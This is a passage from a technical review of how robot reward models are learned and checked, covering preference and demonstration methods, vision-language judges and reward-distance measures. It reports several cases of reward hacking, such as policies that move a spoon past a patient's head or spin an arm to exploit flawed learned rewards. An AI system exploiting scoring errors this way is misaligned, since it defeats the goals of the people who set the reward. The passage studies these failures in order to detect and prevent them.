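The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the problem was the rewards, not the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, almost every recorded trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy could get more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards, and the policy folded the arm and spun it.

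The held-out comparisons didn't reveal this because they came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. Training a policy on the learned reward then produced movements unlike any in that data. Similarly, "avoid the left" would pass every test in which the laptop is on the left.

Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint velocities, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant measurement, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

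Leaving out a relevant measurement was worse. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward network received every relevant measurement, and 4 per cent when it received no measurements of the food. Yet a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food. The reward may therefore need inputs that the policy can do without.

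In the itch-scratching task, adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a working policy. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. The network already had the measurements needed to compute this feature but had not learned to combine them. This is good evidence for teaching features directly, even when they can be computed from the raw data.

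Two other fixes did not work. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty as well. In a preliminary test, performance also remained poor after 50 rounds of adding comparisons of the policy's latest attempts. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to ask for comparisons during training helped on Pong, so this may help on some tasks but not others.

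### Giving a reason with each preference

A comparison reveals which trajectory the person prefers, but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a pretrained language model to turn the reason into a direction in a space of several hundred dimensions. A second network places each trajectory in the same space. ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's reward into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a remainder, and trains the network to meet two conditions:

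- The part along the reason must predict the preference.
- The remainder must be about equal for both trajectories, so that it cannot explain the preference.

A looser version only requires the part along the reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder does.

The main test used four simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table gives the accuracy of reward models trained on images; guessing would score 50 per cent.

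| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The 5 and 17 per cent show that the network had mostly learned colour. Training on all four tasks recovered much of the lost performance without the network being given any reasons, because colour no longer predicted the answer across tasks. Varying the tasks is equivalent to moving the laptop. This variety probably matters for ReCouPLe too, because if the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have taken "larger" to mean "red".

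The gains were smaller when the network received positions and other measurements instead of images, and on the pull task the reasons slightly lowered accuracy. But people may not need to explain every answer. When a model was trained on two tasks with measurements as input, its accuracy on the pick task was 82 per cent with all the reasons and 78 per cent with a quarter of them. A model trained on the pick task alone, without reasons, scored 54 per cent.

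ReCouPLe assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones. In these tests, a computer generated the reasons from the true rewards, and all the robots were simulated. People may give an incomplete reason, or think of one only after choosing.

### Telling the network what to ignore

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language with demonstrations instead of comparisons. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug near a laptop and a person, and describes the scene with 19 numbers for the positions of things and the orientation of its hand. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers matter. Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum entropy loss:

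> masking loss = sum over the irrelevant numbers of |reward after randomly changing that number − original reward|

The penalty discourages the network from using the numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant, but does not delete them. Deleting them worked poorly because the language model makes mistakes, and the network had no way to recover a number that was wrongly marked.

In simulation, a network that received the instruction as an ordinary input needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match Masked IRL. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also compared the two on a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts, using each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories. Masked IRL's picks fell short of the true best by 45 per cent less than the other network's.

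When a person gives a vague instruction, such as "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and guesses what the person was avoiding. It guessed correctly 76 per cent of the time in tests where only one thing mattered.

The mask limits which numbers the reward may use, but not how it uses them. If the instruction is "stay away from the laptop", the position of the robot's hand is relevant, so the masking loss also allows a reward for "avoid the left", which depends only on that position. Only demonstrations with the laptop in different places can rule that reward out, and the experiments included many arrangements of the objects. The mask can also omit something the owner cares about but didn't mention, such as the cup's tilt, and the masking loss then pushes the network to ignore it.

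### Using movement instead of appearance

The same task can look very different from another camera or with another object. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, remove most of this variation before learning the reward. Their method, FLORA, needs five demonstrations of a task:

1. An engineer or an object detector marks the important regions once, such as the gripper and a box. Software then tracks points on them in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the objects.
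2. A language model writes short programs that compute progress from these movements, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in each program. The programs score well if progress rises during the demonstrations and the stages of the task come in the right order.
3. The language model revises the best programs, using two demonstrations held back from the tuning to check that they generalise.
4. During reinforcement learning, FLORA adds the progress score to a separate success signal as potential-based shaping, with bonuses for reaching milestones.

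The researchers learned a reward for opening a box, then used it unchanged to train a real robot arm for 30 minutes in each new condition. The table compares the resulting policies with those trained with the strongest alternative, a reward model pretrained on a large robot dataset.

| Change | Successes with FLORA | Successes with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved slightly | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
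| Box moved further | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| First new box | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Second new box | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Replacing the program with a neural network produced the same pattern Tien and colleagues found. The network tracked progress in successful attempts slightly better than the program did, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97. But when the test also included failed attempts, the network ranked the full set much less accurately than the program did, with a correlation of 0.60 against 0.80. The five demonstrations were all successful, and the program's simple structure seems to have partly made up for the lack of failed examples.

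FLORA follows only the regions marked at the start, so an unmarked laptop has no effect on the progress score. Marking the laptop would not be enough to protect it either, because the score is used for potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Xu and colleagues can therefore prove that the score will not lead the robot away from the task, but the score also cannot make the robot prefer the detour. That preference would have to be part of the success signal, which FLORA does not learn.

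## Using a pretrained vision-language model to judge robot behaviour

Most of the reward models described so far serve a single task, so each new task needs new demonstrations or comparisons. This is impractical for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and may attempt hundreds of tasks. Researchers have therefore begun training a single model to judge many tasks. It takes a video of an attempt and an instruction, such as "carry the cup across the table", and returns a score. Researchers usually start from a vision-language model, a large network pretrained on images, video and text, because it can already recognise cups and tables and connect them with words.

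*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* covers 114 methods that use pretrained models to assess robots. Earlier systems such as Eureka had a language model write reward code for each task. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that such code often needs exact information about the scene, which is rarely available outside a simulator. A vision-language model that judges the robot from video avoids this requirement because it needs only a camera.

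### Five questions a score can answer

All these models return something called a reward, but the survey sorts them into five kinds by what the output represents. The table shows what each kind might return when the arm in the coffee example is halfway along the direct path, moving at 0.2 metres per second.

| Kind of output | Question | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done |
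| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 0.5 |
| Relative | Which of two moments or attempts is better? | Better than a second ago |
| Temporal value | What stage is it at, how long is left, or what return can still be expected? | Carrying, 2.5 seconds left |
| Hybrid | Several of these | 0.5, and not done |

These outputs can disagree. If the cup slips and ends up back where it started, absolute progress should fall to zero, but the expected return may barely change, provided the policy nearly always picks the cup up again. A score based on the time left favours the direct path even when the owner is careful, because the direct path takes 5 seconds and the detour takes 8.

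How accurate a score has to be depends on its use. To pick the best of ten recorded attempts, an engineer only needs to know their order. Reinforcement learning requires more accurate scores, because the robot can learn to exploit scoring errors, which is known as reward hacking.

### Training Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a hybrid model that outputs progress, success and a preference between two videos. They began with Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and added a small output network for each of the three. Each training example has an instruction and two videos. Both videos have eight frames, so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality. The training works as follows:

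1. *Label progress.* Frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T, so a frame a quarter of the way through gets 0.25. The model estimates progress at each frame from that frame and earlier ones only, which lets it score an attempt that is still under way.
2. *Divide progress into ten bins.* The model outputs a probability for each of ten bins between 0 and 1, and the progress score is the average of the bin centres weighted by these probabilities. The bins can represent a scene that might come either early or late in the task, although the average then hides the ambiguity.
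3. *Label success.* A separate output learns to give 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for the others. People sometimes keep recording after they finish, so the researchers inspected ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task really ended.
4. *Compare attempts at the same task.* The model takes in both videos and outputs the probability that the first is better, with a cross-entropy loss for wrong answers. A successful demonstration always beats a failed attempt. Failed attempts therefore become useful without anyone having to decide how much progress each frame shows.
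5. *Mismatch the instruction.* The program pairs videos of two different tasks and supplies the instruction for only one of them. The model learns to prefer the matching video and to give the other one zero progress throughout.
6. *Rewind the video.* The program plays part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The progress labels fall during the backward part, and the model learns to prefer the version that only runs forwards.

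The model predicts preferences separately from progress scores, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would calculate preferences from those scores. Training on comparisons can therefore improve the progress scores only through the layers that all the outputs share.

The training data contain over a million trajectories from people and 21 types of robot. Liang and colleagues deliberately included many failed and clumsy attempts, which earlier methods mostly could not use.

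### How well Robometer ranks attempts and trains robots

Liang and colleagues collected 976 new test trajectories at three institutions, using robots and human hands. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Robometer scored 0.64. The next best model, from *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so about a third of its lead came from the training method and the rest from its larger dataset. RoboReward also gives only five different grades, and tied attempts earn no credit on this measure.

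The next table shows how the comparisons contributed. Its middle column gives the correlation between progress scores and elapsed time in successful videos, a common test of these models.

| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

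The correlation with time hardly changed, while the ranking score doubled. A model can do very well on the common test just by raising its score as the video goes on, but such a model would be little use for telling good attempts from bad ones.

The researchers then had a pretrained policy practise on a real arm, while a reward model scored each attempt and decided when it had succeeded. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes using Robometer, and to 55 per cent using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 per cent using Robometer and ended at 20 per cent using RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because its designers meant it to grade finished attempts, not to decide when to stop them.

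Robometer also helped when the robot had to learn from a fixed mixture of good and poor demonstrations, with success rates on two tasks averaging 2.4 times those of the best alternative. Its lead was smaller in detecting failures in 100 recorded attempts. It scored 0.81 on a measure that balances missed failures against false alarms, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for the general-purpose model GPT-5 mini.

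Robometer cannot detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effects are visible. It also has no output for safety, and Liang and colleagues suggest adding one.

### Making failures out of successes

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on these may give high scores to failures too. Recording failures on purpose takes time, so researchers create examples of failure from the successful demonstrations.

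Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced rewinding in *ReWiND*. If a robot has just grasped a cup, playing the last few frames backwards makes it look as though the robot let go. If the program plays the first six frames of a ten-frame demonstration and then goes back three, the progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall to 0.3. Without rewound videos, the correlation between the model's ranking of attempts and the true ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

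Zhang and colleagues also marked only the first frame's position, to stop the model from using the frame number as its progress estimate. When they marked every frame's position, the scores tracked progress through successful demonstrations of new tasks more closely but ranked the attempts of partly trained policies less well.

ReWiND is a small network that can score new tasks in a robot's own workplace after learning from a large public dataset and about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks there. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success across five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent, while practice with another reward model raised it only from 8 to 10. A person still had to signal each success. The local demonstrations are essential, since the ranking correlation fell to 0.18 without them. In Liang and colleagues' tests in unfamiliar settings,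 ReWiND's ranking score was only 0.01, even after training on Robometer's million trajectories. Reward models that start from a large vision-language model can judge attempts in places they have no demonstrations from, which is their main advantage.

RoboReward manufactures failures in two other ways. The first keeps the video and uses a language model to change the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt at "clean the pot on the stove", or a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. The second cuts a successful video short. RoboReward then learns to grade each attempt from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement.

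Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues chose grades after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no judgement of success. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score, and people find grades easier to assign consistently.

Removing all the manufactured failures from training raised the smaller RoboReward model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 grades on the full benchmark. But on the part of the benchmark where all the failures came from real robot policies, the error hardly changed (0.81 with the manufactured failures and 0.80 without). The rest of the benchmark contains the same kinds of manufactured failures as the training data, so its results are weaker evidence that training on them helps a model recognise real failures.

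The survey explains why rewound and cut-off videos might not resemble real failures. A dropped cup falls and spills, whereas a cup in a rewound video moves back along its original path. A model trained on cut-off videos learns to give partial credit for unfinished work. Neither kind of video shows a robot carefully putting a cup down in the wrong place.

Even so, RoboReward worked well on a real robot arm. The table compares policies trained with different sources of reward, each tested in 20 trials. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

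| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

### Tasks that take different amounts of time

The label t/T is accurate only if progress is steady, which it isn't in a task such as folding a T-shirt. Flattening a crumpled shirt may take a few seconds or more than a minute. Chen and colleagues found that the same state, a fully flattened shirt, could be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

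Their method, SARM, has people mark the stages of each demonstration and gives each stage a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to its average share of the time:

> progress = shares of all finished stages + share of the current stage × fraction of it completed

If picking up the coffee takes 20 per cent of the time on average and carrying it takes 60 per cent, an arm halfway through carrying is at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, however long the pick-up took. One network estimates the stage from video and the arm's joint positions, and another estimates the fraction of that stage completed.

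Chen and colleagues used these scores to improve imitation learning. When training the policy, they gave full weight to the parts of a demonstration where progress rises quickly and none to the parts where it falls. They tested this on 200 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations of mixed quality, with 12 trials per condition.

| Training | Successes from a flat shirt | Successes from a crumpled shirt |
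|---|---|---|
| Copying everything | 1 | 0 |
| Copying only demonstrations under 2 minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighting by ReWiND's progress scores | 6 | 3 |
| Weighting by SARM's progress scores | 10 | 8 |

Speed alone was therefore a poor guide to quality for the harder task. But people had to mark the stages in 700 shirt-folding demonstrations to produce SARM's scores, which is some of the work a general judge is supposed to save. Its successor, *SARM2* (2026), reduces this work by using a set of 22 basic actions that many tasks share.

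### Scoring the change between two moments

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare two moments of an attempt and output a *hop*, the change in progress as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. A gain is divided by the progress still to be made, and a loss by the progress already made. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = +0.5, and going from 0.6 to 0.3 is −0.3 ÷ 0.6 = −0.5. If the model predicted raw changes, adding them up could put progress above 1 or below 0, whereas applying hops one after another always keeps it between 0 and 1.

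Small errors still build up along the chain, so Tan and colleagues average three estimates of progress, made by comparing the current moment with the previous one, with the start and with an image of the goal. Using only one of the three estimates lowered the success rate on three real tasks from 85 per cent to between 63 and 70 per cent. The model also uses several camera views because a gripper often hides the object it is holding.

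Progress scores can mislead a robot even when they are accurate. It seems natural to reward the robot at each step for the rise in progress. With discounting, the total of these rewards is:

> (1 − γ) × discounted sum of progress at each later step − progress at the start

The robot therefore earns more reward the longer it stays in states with high progress. Suppose a plug is almost in its socket, with progress at 0.9, and a final push will either insert it fully or knock it back to the start. The push gains 0.1 if it works and loses 0.9 if it fails. Ignoring later attempts, the push is worthwhile only if it works more than nine times in ten, so the robot may learn to just hold the plug near the socket.

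Tan and colleagues address this by giving a reward of 1 for completing the task and adding progress only as potential-based shaping, which does not change which behaviour is best. Without this, success on the three tasks fell from 85 to 41 per cent. But the robot counts a task as complete when the same model's progress estimate reaches 0.95, so shaping gives no protection if the model wrongly scores an unfinished task that highly.

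On eight real tasks, after the model was adapted with one demonstration of each, policies succeeded 95 per cent of the time on average after about an hour of practice. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for success reached 68 per cent, and copying 50 demonstrations reached 10 per cent. In simulation, policies learned faster with the progress scores, but their final success rates were nearly the same with them (81 per cent) as without them (80 per cent).

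Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three models from one vision-language model. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and one decides whether the task is complete. Training lowered the average error in progress from 0.38 to 0.30, which is still large. Always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames were. But the progress scores improved policies in simulation and on four real tasks. A badly calibrated score can help if it tends to rise when the robot does better.

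### Whether the task is done, and how the owner wants it done

These judges mostly estimate how far a task has progressed towards the ending shown in demonstrations, and rarely infer one person's preferences about how the robot should do it. In the coffee example, a demonstration that carries the cup over the laptop and one that carries it around both get progress labels that rise to 1. RoboReward's rubric grades the final state, so both would score 5. Adding "keep away from the laptop" to the instruction may not help, because the cup is no longer near the laptop by the end.

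A judge can learn such preferences if people supply them. Torne and colleagues' model, which the survey classes as a relative model, learns from comparisons of separate qualities such as speed and hygiene. An engineer could also use a general judge to check that the cup arrived and a small reward learned from the owner to choose the route. Both routes would earn the same reward for completion, so the owner's preference would decide between them.

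Several methods learn from videos of people doing chores, scoring each frame by how long before the end of the video it occurs. These scores can mislead because people pause and get distracted. If someone stops to answer the phone while opening a microwave, every frame before the call is scored as further from the goal than it was.

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, use movement instead. Their method works as follows:

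1. Software tracks points on the relevant objects, such as the microwave door, in videos filmed from the person's own viewpoint.
2. A network learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame, given the current image and how far through the video it is.
3. When the robot attempts the task, the software tracks the same kinds of points and compares their actual movement with the network's predictions.
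4. The robot practises to increase the agreement, starting from a policy that copies ten demonstrations on the robot itself.

The reward at each step is:

> sum over the tracked points of the cosine of the angle between predicted and actual movement, or 0 if the cosine is negative

A point that moves exactly as predicted earns 1, one that moves 60 degrees off earns 0.5, and one that moves sideways or backwards earns 0. A pause in a human video now affects only the predictions for that moment. The reward also depends on how the object moves, not on what moves it, which helps it carry over from a hand to a gripper. An hour of practice on a real robot raised success on a task by more than 30 per cent. Across several tasks, the policies matched or beat those trained with earlier rewards learned from human video.

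Verghese and Atkeson describe their predictions as a model of human preferences at each step. When trained on videos of many people, the model learns how people usually move an object. In principle, training it only on videos of a careful owner would teach it to expect the cup to swing out around the laptop. But the cosine doesn't measure speed, so a robot that jerks a full cup along the right route gets as much reward per step as one that carries it gently.

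## Checking a learned reward before the robot acts on it

A learned reward can fit its training data well and still give its highest score to behaviour nobody wants. Engineers can check for such errors before the robot acts on the reward, with methods that range from a few minutes of computing to training a whole policy.

### Accuracy on held-out data

The easiest check is to keep some of people's judgements out of the training data and see how well the reward model predicts them. Lee and colleagues saved several versions of a reward model during training, measured each version's error on held-out attempts at three simulated tasks, and used each version to train policies. More accurate versions tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

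The reward that Tien and colleagues learned for feeding a patient also did well on held-out comparisons, but it produced a poor policy. Lee and colleagues had already trained their policies on demonstrations, so those policies probably stayed closer to the behaviour in the test data.

The coffee example shows how much a reward's test accuracy depends on which comparisons are held out. Both the careful and the indifferent reward rank the ordinary detour above the long one. The indifferent reward therefore predicts all of a careful owner's held-out comparisons correctly if they involve only detours, but only one of the three if they cover all three pairs of paths.

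### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Vision-language models that judge a robot's progress are usually tested by how well their scores correlate with elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. A program that ignores the video and returns the elapsed time gets a perfect correlation of 1.000, but its scores would also keep rising after the robot dropped a cup.

In November 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduced RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 real-robot videos covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. All the videos show learned policies at work, so the failures are real. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and whether each camera view showed enough to judge it. Four tests target situations that could easily mislead a judge.

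| Test | Example | What a good judge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes wiping movements with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that cleans the table |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot places an object neatly in the wrong place | Score it below a correct placement |
| Achievement later lost | The robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
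| Decisive view missing | The camera cannot see where the object ended up | Report that it cannot tell |

The study covered 27 judges. Nineteen were built for robotics, and most of the rest were general-purpose vision-language models. To measure how well they detect setbacks, the study compared their scores from one second to the next. Progress changed at 17,381 of these steps, and 1,702 of the changes were setbacks. A judge whose score always rose would be right about 90 per cent of the changes, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge detects setbacks.

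The *F1 score* avoids this problem by combining *precision* (the share of a judge's alarms that are real setbacks) with *recall* (the share of real setbacks that set off an alarm).

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. The table shows results from a single camera.

| Judge | Correlation with time | Precision | Recall | F1 for setbacks |
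|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | no alarms | 0% | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 21% | 4% | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 18% | 26% | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 28% | 27% | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 70% | 24% | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 74% | 24% | 0.366 |

RoboReward-4B does well on the usual test but misses 96 per cent of setbacks, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes within an attempt. But even GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest F1 of any judge with one camera, misses three in four setbacks.

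### Good at choosing attempts, poor at following them

The best judges are much more useful for comparing whole attempts. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, the attempt with GPT-6.1 Sol's highest final score was the most complete one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. Every attempt in Robometer's top tenth by final score was a full success, as were 93 per cent of those in RoboReward's top tenth, compared with 47 per cent in a random selection. RoboReward can therefore filter a dataset well even though it detects hardly any setbacks.

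Some judges are not good enough for this. The first two tests include 34 failed attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6 per cent of these failures as highly as a typical success at the same task, and Robometer did so for 9 per cent. VLAC-Cut, which had the best F1 among the single-camera robotics judges, did so for half.

Errors that look like progress were the hardest to detect. General-purpose models shown a whole video lowered their scores after 12 to 39 per cent of drops and failed releases, but after at most 6 per cent of placements in the wrong location. The robotics judges did better on wrong placements, though none detected more than half of them.

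Results varied widely when a robot lost progress it had made. In one video, a robot knocks over a bookshelf it has been filling. Five of nine judges cut their scores to almost zero, while two gave higher scores at the end than before the fall. Robometer detected 55 per cent of such setbacks and RoboReward detected none, but the setbacks came from only seven attempts.

No judge could report that the view it needed was missing. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most of the general-purpose models still reported progress when comparing two moments. The instructions allowed only "better" or "worse", so this doesn't show whether the models would have reported the problem if they had a third option. When they scored the whole video instead, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is sensible.

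More camera views can help a model detect setbacks. On 205 clips filmed from three angles, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 score for setbacks rose from 0.35 with one view to 0.51 with all three.

### The case for collecting bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, blame such errors on a shortage of bad examples. A reward model needs to learn from both good and bad behaviour to tell them apart. Bad text is easy to generate for training a language model, but collecting a robot's failures takes time and can break things. Researchers who train policies by imitation also tend to discard failed attempts. Reward models then have to rely on general knowledge or artificial failures such as rewound videos.

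Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on data from RoboArena, a project in which people run several policies on the same task, without being told which is which, and score the results. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which uses a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to score shuffled video frames. They counted how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the person did, which random guessing would do 50 per cent of the time.

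| Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Turning objects or pouring | low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |

They also filmed their own robot trying to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. In another video, nuts spilled outside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

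The ranking test may make the models look worse than they are. Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over the whole video, so a slow attempt can beat a quick one just by lasting longer. Ranking attempts by the score at the end of the video might have agreed better with people's judgments.

They then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but they helped with tool use only when the prompt also showed how the score should change during a failure.

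Nobody had labelled the failures moment by moment, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the person's preference and used the scores of the worse attempt as the example. This improved accuracy by about 10 per cent on tool use and pouring. All the examples came from the tasks being tested, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks.

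*Position* also answers several objections:

- *Vision-language models have already seen accidents online.* Those videos rarely show robots, and nobody has labelled how strongly to penalise each mistake.
- *The real problem is that cameras cannot measure force or touch.* This matters, but people can spot these failures without such measurements.
- *It would be safer to have the model estimate its own uncertainty.* A model that has seen only successes has no good way to learn how often it wrongly approves a failure.
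- *Engineers could write rules that a computer can check.* Such rules have been hard to scale to open-ended tasks, though they could complement a learned reward.

The main claim seems right, and Robometer provides stronger evidence for it, because training on failed attempts improved its ranking of new ones. But the kind of failure matters. VLAC-Cut was trained on attempts that included failures and recoveries, yet it detected only 15 per cent of the setbacks that undid an achievement. Tian and colleagues mainly want laboratories and companies to stop throwing away data from failures that already happen, which would cost much less than causing new ones.

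### Looking at what scores highest

A held-out test weights every example equally, but planning and policy training favor the trajectories with the highest scores. Engineers can therefore score a large, varied set of trajectories and watch the highest-scoring ones. For the coffee robot, the set should include paths over the laptop, trips that stop halfway and arms that spin in place, with the laptop in several positions. If the learned reward is "avoid the left", a path over a laptop on the right will score near the top.

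People can also judge imagined behaviour while the reward is still being learned. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a reward model trained this way recognised every unsafe state in a test set, although the agent had never visited one during training. Rival methods could get feedback only on states the agent had visited, which were seldom unsafe, and their agents often crashed when deployed.

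This check finds only errors that appear in the set of trajectories. A policy in training may later learn behavior that nobody thought to include in that set.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is known, as in a simulated benchmark, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. Two rewards can differ greatly in scale or shaping and still favour the same behaviour, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they agree.

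Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores these differences. It first adjusts the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′:

> adjusted reward = reward(s, a, s′) + average of [γ × reward(s′, A, S′) − reward(s, A, S′) − γ × reward(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Shaping changes the reward for a particular move and the rewards for random moves by amounts that cancel out. EPIC then calculates the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test moves:

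> distance = √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. In the coffee example, every trip starts and ends in the same place, so shaping adds the same amount to each return. Correlating the returns of the three paths is therefore enough to compute the distance. The true penalty is 2 per second spent above the laptop.

| Learned penalty | Paths from best to worst | Distance |
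|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detour, long detour, direct | 0 |
| 1.6 | Detour, long detour, direct | 0.13 |
| 1 | Detour, direct, long detour | 0.46 |
| 0 | Direct, detour, long detour | 0.82 |

If the test included only the two detours, all four distances would be 0.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much return a robot can lose by optimising the wrong reward:

> loss ≤ 16 × K × size of the true reward × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

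K is larger when the test moves poorly represent what the optimal policies do. If the test leaves out a move that one of these policies makes, no finite K works, so the guarantee no longer holds. The bound is also loose, since 16 ÷ (1 − γ) is 1,600 at γ = 0.99.

An experiment in a simulated maze demonstrated the problem of coverage. One of the rewards tested, called Mirage, matches the true reward everywhere except at a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

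| Reward | Distance, random test moves | Distance, random and expert moves | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Random movement rarely reached the remote spot, so Mirage looked almost perfect. Mixing random and expert movement covered more of the maze and revealed Mirage's flaw.

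*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also ignore differences that average out over a movement's possible outcomes. Suppose a movement spills the coffee half the time. A penalty of 2 for each spill then has the same effect on planning as a penalty of 1 each time the robot makes that movement, but EPIC treats them as different rewards.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from a change of policy that looks like an improvement under the learned reward. When the distance is small, no such change can do much harm under the true reward, but when it is large, at least one does. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC lacks this guarantee when the loss is measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

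In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The STARC distance was harder to estimate for a simulated robot arm, where sampling noise put two equivalent rewards 0.90 apart instead of 0. The distances still put the test rewards in the right order. Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on how actions lead to states, so engineers have to recalculate it for a different arm.

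Neither distance can check a reward learned from a real owner, because nobody can write down that owner's true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models learned from different data or by different methods, and trusting a result more if several models agree. But models that all lack the same feature will agree and still be wrong.

### Bounding how much a policy could lose

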